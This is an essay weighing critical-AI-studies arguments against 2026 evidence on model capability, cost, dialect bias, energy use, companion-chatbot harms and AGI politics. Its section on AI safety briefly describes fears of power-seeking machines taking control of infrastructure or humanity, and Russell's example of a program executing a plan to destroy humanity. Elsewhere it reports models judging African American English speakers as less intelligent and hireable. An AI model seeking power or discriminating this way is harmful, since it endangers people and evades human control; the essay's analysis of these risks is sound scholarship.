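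The change since 2024 is even greater in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the count of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

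Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude could not have copied a proof from its training data. But MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, beginning in a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In February, Chen and colleagues had claimed only that models had reached the first two of their tiers. This result belongs in the third, at least for a model and a mathematician together.

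Anthropic's Riemann proof also answers Goodlad and Stoerger's worry that models cannot ensure the truth of their output. That may be so of a model alone, but a proof checker can guarantee that a proof is correct. The checker does not give people an understanding of the proof, however. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute, which offers $1 million for solving the problem, will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof. Goodlad's distinction between a finished product and the thinking behind it is therefore useful even when the product is certainly correct.

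### Uneven abilities

Mitchell's main evidence against general intelligence is the strange pattern of the models' mistakes. Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, and every model in the study did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. Mitchell also notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones.

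Those models are now old, and their errors are poor evidence about current ones. Current models are still uneven, but in a different way. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup. One organisation's research tasks are a small sample, but they are closer than a game is to the work an employer would want done.

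*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field when their training covers it well and answers can be checked exactly. This explanation fits both kinds of result. Lean provides such a check for mathematics, and a win condition provides one for a game, but there is no equivalent for deciding which finding in a report matters most. The paper predates Astra and judged machines that adapt efficiently to new situations to be well out of reach, so its explanation may not last either. For now, it describes the evidence better than "stochastic parrot" or "human-level intelligence" does.

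Chen and colleagues could answer that people are uneven too, and that plenty of intelligent people would fail Epoch's test. That is a fair defence of the word "general", but it gives less support to the claim that a model can take over a professional's job, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI.

### Goodlad's statements of August 2026

Goodlad has said that there is hardly a sentence in the 2024 special issue she would not stand behind. That is easiest to defend for the issue's history of language models, which Stone still relies on in his 2026 paper. The test results also don't affect the issue's concerns about labour or about what writing is for. But the October 2024 issue also included "Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models", by the computer scientist Samuel Bowman. In the version he circulated in 2023, Bowman held that LLMs often appear to learn and use representations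 of the outside world, and that human performance is not an upper limit on theirs. Both claims have held up well, and they are hard to reconcile with Goodlad's argument about signifiers and signs.

Her second statement, in the University of California Press interview, is that running the models often costs considerably more than employing the workers they can supposedly replace, and that they can rarely replace those workers. ARC-AGI-3 supports her on cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. At that rate, $18,817 would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts, many times the number of games in the test.

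Evidence from software suggests that AI can cost less than human labor. GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the program behind its Copilot coding assistant. In "The Codebase Rewrite is Back" (November 2026), Engineer's Codex puts the AI bill at about $120,000 and reports the lead engineer's estimate that the work would once have taken a team a year or two. Employing even two American engineers for a year would normally cost more than $120,000. The bill excludes the salaries of the people who directed and checked the work, and the estimate comes from a company that sells AI coding tools. Still, the gap is wide enough that Goodlad's "often" cannot cover programming of this kind.

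Goodlad's "rarely can replace" claim is better supported. Engineers still ran the GitHub project, and Epoch's results suggest that its researchers' jobs are safe from current models. But an employer can need fewer people without completely replacing anyone, and her wording doesn't address that possibility. She acknowledges in the same interview that Anthropic's coding tool will probably change how developers work.

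Better evidence would come from employers who gave the same varied assignments to staff and to models, had reviewers grade the results without knowing who had produced them, and recorded how much checking and correction the work needed. If models met the professional standard across many kinds of work, including kinds without an exact test of success, the critics' claim about capability would be wrong, whether or not their argument about *vouloir-dire* holds. If models kept failing outside mathematics, games and code, Chen and colleagues would have to explain what the word "general" adds to their claim.

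## Present harms, talk of AGI and the dispute with AI safety

The critics also argue that when politicians and journalists discuss a superintelligence that nobody has built, they neglect the damage that existing systems do. Goodlad and Stoerger call this damage "actually existing harms". Their list includes bias, copyright infringement, energy use, misinformation, badly paid data work, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies that lobby legislators. They make the charge of distraction most directly about the climate. Companies promise that future AI will help to solve climate change, and Goodlad and Stoerger reply that this wishful thinking draws attention away from the electricity that data centres use now.

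Some items on the list are more complicated than it suggests. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The judge had objected to the company's downloading of pirated copies but had ruled that training a model on books was lawful. Bias and energy use are the two harms researchers have measured most closely since 2024.

### Prejudice against a dialect

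Critics of AI often rely on a single embarrassing output, such as Google's claim that Barack Obama was a Muslim president. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), themselves working in critical AI studies, object to this habit in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*. Their example is the extra fingers that image generators used to draw on human hands, a fault that many critiques featured and newer models no longer have. Because these systems' outputs are probabilistic, they argue, critics should sample them many times instead of collecting anecdotes.

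Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, did this with a method from sociolinguistics. In a "matched guise" experiment, people hear similar content in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked them what each writer was like, without mentioning race. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". They tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using adjectives from a series of studies that had recorded Americans' racial stereotypes since 1933.

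When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, its top adjectives were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For writers of African American English, they were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. Across the models, the hidden stereotypes most resembled those recorded in people in 1933 and were more negative than any recorded in the human studies. A general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling did not adequately explain the result. Training on human feedback widened the gap because it improved the models' statements about race but not their judgments of the dialect.

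The models also assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In the version of the study published in Nature in August 2024, they convicted 68.7% of hypothetical defendants who spoke the dialect and 62.1% of those who spoke standard English. They imposed death sentences at rates of 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. No court decides cases this way, so the trials show prejudice in the models rather than harm to real defendants. Hiring is a more realistic worry, since companies already sell LLMs for screening job applications.

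Later models show the same prejudice. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts. The texts in each pair differed only in dialect. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

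| Question | Change, in percentage points | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest number, for professional tone, is the least informative, because someone might say that a text lacks a professional tone since employers expect standard English, without thinking any less of the writer. That explanation does not apply to judgments of intelligence. In a separate experiment that used names instead of dialect, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the discrimination that auditors look for but not the less visible kind. The study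 is limited because Törnberg constructed the text pairs by applying a list of dialect features, some models refused some questions, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

Employers usually compare job candidates, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model saw both versions together. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to the training data as a cause, since African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, tend to give the dialect lower scores.

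Language models improved at almost everything developers measure between GPT-2 and GPT-5, but this prejudice persisted. That is good evidence for the view behind the title "Beyond Chatbot-K", that a higher version number does not by itself make a product better for the people it affects.

### Energy per query and energy in total

The evidence for the critics' claims about energy is weaker. Goodlad and Stoerger cite an estimate that a ChatGPT query uses, on average, ten times as much energy as a search engine query. This ratio is usually based on figures of about 3 watt-hours (Wh) for a chatbot query and 0.3 Wh for a search. The search figure comes from a statement Google made in 2009.

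Recent estimates of the electricity used by a chatbot query are about a tenth of the old figure. OpenAI gives 0.34 Wh for an average query and Google gives 0.24 Wh for a median text prompt, according to *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026). *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for large models and concludes that widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) helps explain the difference. One early measurement, which averaged 4 Wh a prompt, came from a system that handled prompts one at a time. Commercial systems process many users' prompts together, so each prompt uses less electricity.

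All three companies have an interest in reporting low numbers, and OpenAI did not publish the method behind its figure. But in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (2026) found that five independent estimates for ordinary chat differ by less than a factor of two. A short question to a chatbot therefore uses about as much energy as a web search did in 2009. The tenfold ratio could still be right if a search now uses only 0.03 Wh, but Google has not published a current figure, and it now puts AI summaries above many search results.

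Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a query uses 3.91 Wh if its output is fifteen times the typical length, as when a model works through a hard problem. Ten times the old search figure is, if anything, too low for such a query.

Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion queries a day would need 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 1.7 if one query in ten were long. American data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, or roughly 480 gigawatt-hours a day. Short chatbot questions are a very small part of that load. Training, video, software agents and computing unrelated to AI account for far more, so the figures for chatbot queries can't be used to estimate how much electricity AI uses in total.

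Bahi gives a simple formula for converting personal use into demand on the grid. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, they draw E/24 gigawatts on average. If each person asked ten short questions a day, at 0.3 Wh each, they would draw 0.125 gigawatts. If each instead ran software agents using 100 Wh a day, a figure invented for illustration, they would draw about 4 gigawatts, the output of four large nuclear reactors.

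The forecasts that Goodlad and Stoerger cite concern this larger total. One, from MIT Technology Review, is that AI in the United States could use as much electricity a year by 2028 as 22% of the country's households. Their argument about the grid is therefore much stronger than their comparison with search, but it gives a student little reason to feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question.

### Companion chatbots

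In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become attached to one of its chatbots before he died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at sixteen, brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. Goodlad and Stoerger treat such cases as the gravest result of the ELIZA effect.

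It is hard to prove what caused any one death, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons that put them at risk. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week express suicidal intent to ChatGPT, which is a measure of how many vulnerable users it has, not of how many it harms or helps. The evidence about companies' decisions is more direct. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children.

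Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy". Its product is likely to remain available under a new owner. In "Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction" (December 2026), the company says that a buyer has bid more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service will keep running. The buyer will receive adult users' data, but not the accounts or data of users under eighteen. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's "42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats" (November 2026).

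### Why companies talk about AGI

Others had already set such harms against talk of AGI. Goodlad and Stone wrote from within AI ethics, the research community that has concentrated on present harms and on power. In August 2023 Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published an article in *Scientific American* called "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". A few months earlier, executives and scientists had signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. Bender and Hanna replied that regulators should look at wrongful arrests, discrimination and fake pornography, and should not base their agenda on the industry's fantasies. In *The AI Con*, they extend the argument to unreliable and unjust products in health care, education, government and policing. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* presents AGI as a sequel to ChatGPT's marketing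 success, with little evidence for how large the next advance will be.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave a different explanation in their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle". The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideals back to twentieth-century eugenics. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), Torres says that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but the founders of DeepMind already believed that superintelligence would be the pivotal event in human history. Torres belonged to these movements for ten years and worked on AI safety.

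If Torres is right, "hype" does not fully describe AGI talk, since many of the people who talk this way believe what they say. They may still be wrong, but the eugenic ancestry of an idea does not make it false. The statistician Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation, which scientists use every day.

"Beyond Chatbot-K" and its special issue cover a wider range than these works. The issue brings together the harms, the history of the engineering and the politics of AGI for humanities readers, who would otherwise have to look for them in separate literatures. Goodlad and Stoerger recommend the essay alongside Gebru and Torres's paper for what it says about AGI.

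Other scholars seem to have made little use of "Beyond Chatbot-K". In *(Un)stable diffusions*, the introduction to a December 2024 special issue on generative AI, McKelvey, Redden and colleagues cite Gebru and Torres and an earlier essay that Goodlad wrote with Katherine Bode, but not this one. Sano-Franchini (2026), in *What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?*, discusses Goodlad's introduction to the journal's first issue and finds its definition of "critical" too broad to be useful. Goodlad seems to have influenced the field more through the journal and the teaching guide than through this essay.

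### The reply from AI safety

The AI safety research community concentrates on severe risks from more capable systems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who review its most alarming positions, describe a central fear that power-seeking machines will take control of critical infrastructure or of humanity. Safety researchers answer Goodlad and Stone's claim that language models do not understand anything by saying that danger depends on what a system does. A chess program, for example, needs no awareness to beat its opponent. In Human Compatible (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an expert who reads a program's code and finds that it will carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change the expert's prediction.

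The critics' own examples support Russell's point. A companion chatbot can harm a teenager without intending to communicate anything, and a model can reject a job applicant without holding an opinion. The critics accept that systems without understanding already do serious damage, so they cannot use the lack of understanding to rule out worse damage later. They need to argue instead that the systems will not become capable enough or that people will keep them under control.

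Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue in which Gebru and Torres's paper appeared, made such an argument to Hendrix in May 2024. He expected AI's future to be "much more mundane", bounded by business practices and the needs of the market. That forecast looks less secure now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof is a long way from a seizure of power, and safety researchers have to show how a system would get from one to the other.

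### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether one concern displaces another. Their paper, "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", was published in PNAS in 2025. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

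Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them much more than extinction did. The simplest version of the distraction argument therefore looks wrong about the public.

The experiments don't test a stronger version of the claim. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not what they would think after years of such coverage. Nor did they study editors, legislators or funders, who have to divide limited space, time and money. Metcalf's complaint was about these groups. He told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and he asked what other views this crowds out. In the same interview, Shazeda Ahmed, who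 studies the AI safety community, said that some computer scientists had taken that community's money as an ordinary research grant without asking about the ideas behind it.

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction warning in her annual address to the European Parliament. The AI Act that the European Union adopted the following year still deals mostly with present uses, including hiring, credit and policing, and adds some duties for makers of the most powerful models. In this case the warning did not displace legislators' older concerns, though one law cannot show what happens elsewhere.

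### A bill and a lawsuit

The two camps have sometimes supported the same bill. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It was meant to prevent disasters, such as an attack that caused many deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Goodlad and Stoerger, who elsewhere call AGI a marketing term, support the bill. They quote the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who called it "modest" and said that its defeat would show the power of money in American politics.

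Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for risky decisions. Critics on the AI ethics side could have made the same objection. Goodlad and Stoerger could support the bill anyway because they distrust the companies that lobbied against it, and wanting the law to bind OpenAI doesn't require believing that OpenAI is about to build a superintelligence.

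A November 2026 lawsuit relies on similar common ground. According to Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", the consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence, they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

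Bender and Hanna treat such warnings as advertising, while the plaintiffs treat them as admissions. A critic who thinks the warnings are insincere could still support the suit by arguing that a company should not frighten the public to promote its products. But the remedy addresses the fears raised in AI safety better than the harms Goodlad and Stoerger list. An order against building new models would leave existing ones in use, including those that rate job applicants lower because of their dialect.
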